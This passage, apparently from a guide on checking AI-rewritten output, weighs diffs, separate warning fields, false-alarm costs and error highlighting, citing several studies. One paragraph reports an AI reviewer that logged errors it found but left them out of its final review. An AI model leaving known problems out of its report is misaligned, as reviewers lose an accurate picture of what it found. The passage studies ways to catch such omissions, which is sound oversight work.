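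If an intermediary changes one word in 20, a diff of a 1,000-word transcript has 50 marks, and spending five seconds on each takes about as long as reading the transcript. Most marks may also be false alarms, as up to four in five would have been on the public West Frisian recordings. Marking only changes to names, doses, numbers and negations saves time but may hide a bad edit elsewhere, such as "seizure" becoming "see you soon".

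A diff also shows only what the intermediary changed. If the upstream system wrote a wrong but plausible dose and the intermediary copied it, the diff marks nothing, and a reader may assume the unmarked text has been checked.

When the AI rewrites text more heavily, a program can compare selected items, such as calculations, instead of words. In Kim and Lee's library problem, a program that listed the calculations in the solver's text that were missing from the translation would have found only one, 42 + 126.

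### Warnings in a field of their own

If warnings have a separate field, the intermediary doesn't have to fit them into its prose, and later rewrites don't touch them. A program can copy failed runs, range warnings and blank entries into the field directly from the raw output, and a check at a handoff between agents can add more.

A model may find an error but leave it out of its main text. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that caught 27% of the errors planted in 115 scientific papers. It had recorded some of the others in its review log but left them out of the final review. A required field for unresolved problems, filled from the log, might have recovered them.

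Some evidence suggests that people use separate comments. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they also saw a model's written criticisms. That result concerns correctly detected flaws, and criticisms of sound summaries could also lead people to see flaws that aren't there.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the reader spends two minutes looking into each warning:

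| Warning rule | Wrong outputs with a warning | Right outputs with a warning | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 16 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 7.1 hours |
| Strict | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 2.0 hours |

Both rules have a d′ of about 1.7. The sensitive rule finds six more errors for about five more hours of work, which may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for meeting notes. Under that rule, more than nine in ten warnings are false alarms, and people who learn this may stop reading the field.

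Readers will take an empty warnings field to mean that the raw output had no warnings, even if nobody checked. The reformatted output should therefore have different entries for "no warnings in the raw output" and "nobody checked."

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting puts the warning where the reader is already looking. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment on highlighting by researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's business researchers had 70 hours to write two company profiles using ChatGPT drafts that contained errors and omissions. One group saw plain drafts. Another saw likely errors highlighted in orange, with missing information listed in blue below. A third group also saw purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and trusted sources.

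| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first profile | – | no significant difference | 43% |
| Extra time, second profile | – | no significant difference | 61% |

People without highlighting also missed more errors than those with it, by 31% on the first profile and 10% on the second. Marking text that was probably fine took a lot of extra time and didn't help people find more omissions. The time difference for the simpler version wasn't significant, but that doesn't prove it took no extra time, especially as the article doesn't give the number of participants.

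The groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, which the researchers read as a sign of overconfidence. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole's MIT account of the study, lead researcher Gosline argues that organisations should therefore build such checks into their processes instead of relying on people's judgement.

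The highlights were better than a working product could reliably provide, because people as well as software prepared them. A real highlighter would mark some true statements and miss some false ones. The article doesn't report how often people removed correct text, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate or d′. The researchers deliberately left some errors unhighlighted, which could have shown whether highlighting some errors made people more likely to overlook the others. But the published figures combine all the missed errors, so we can't tell.
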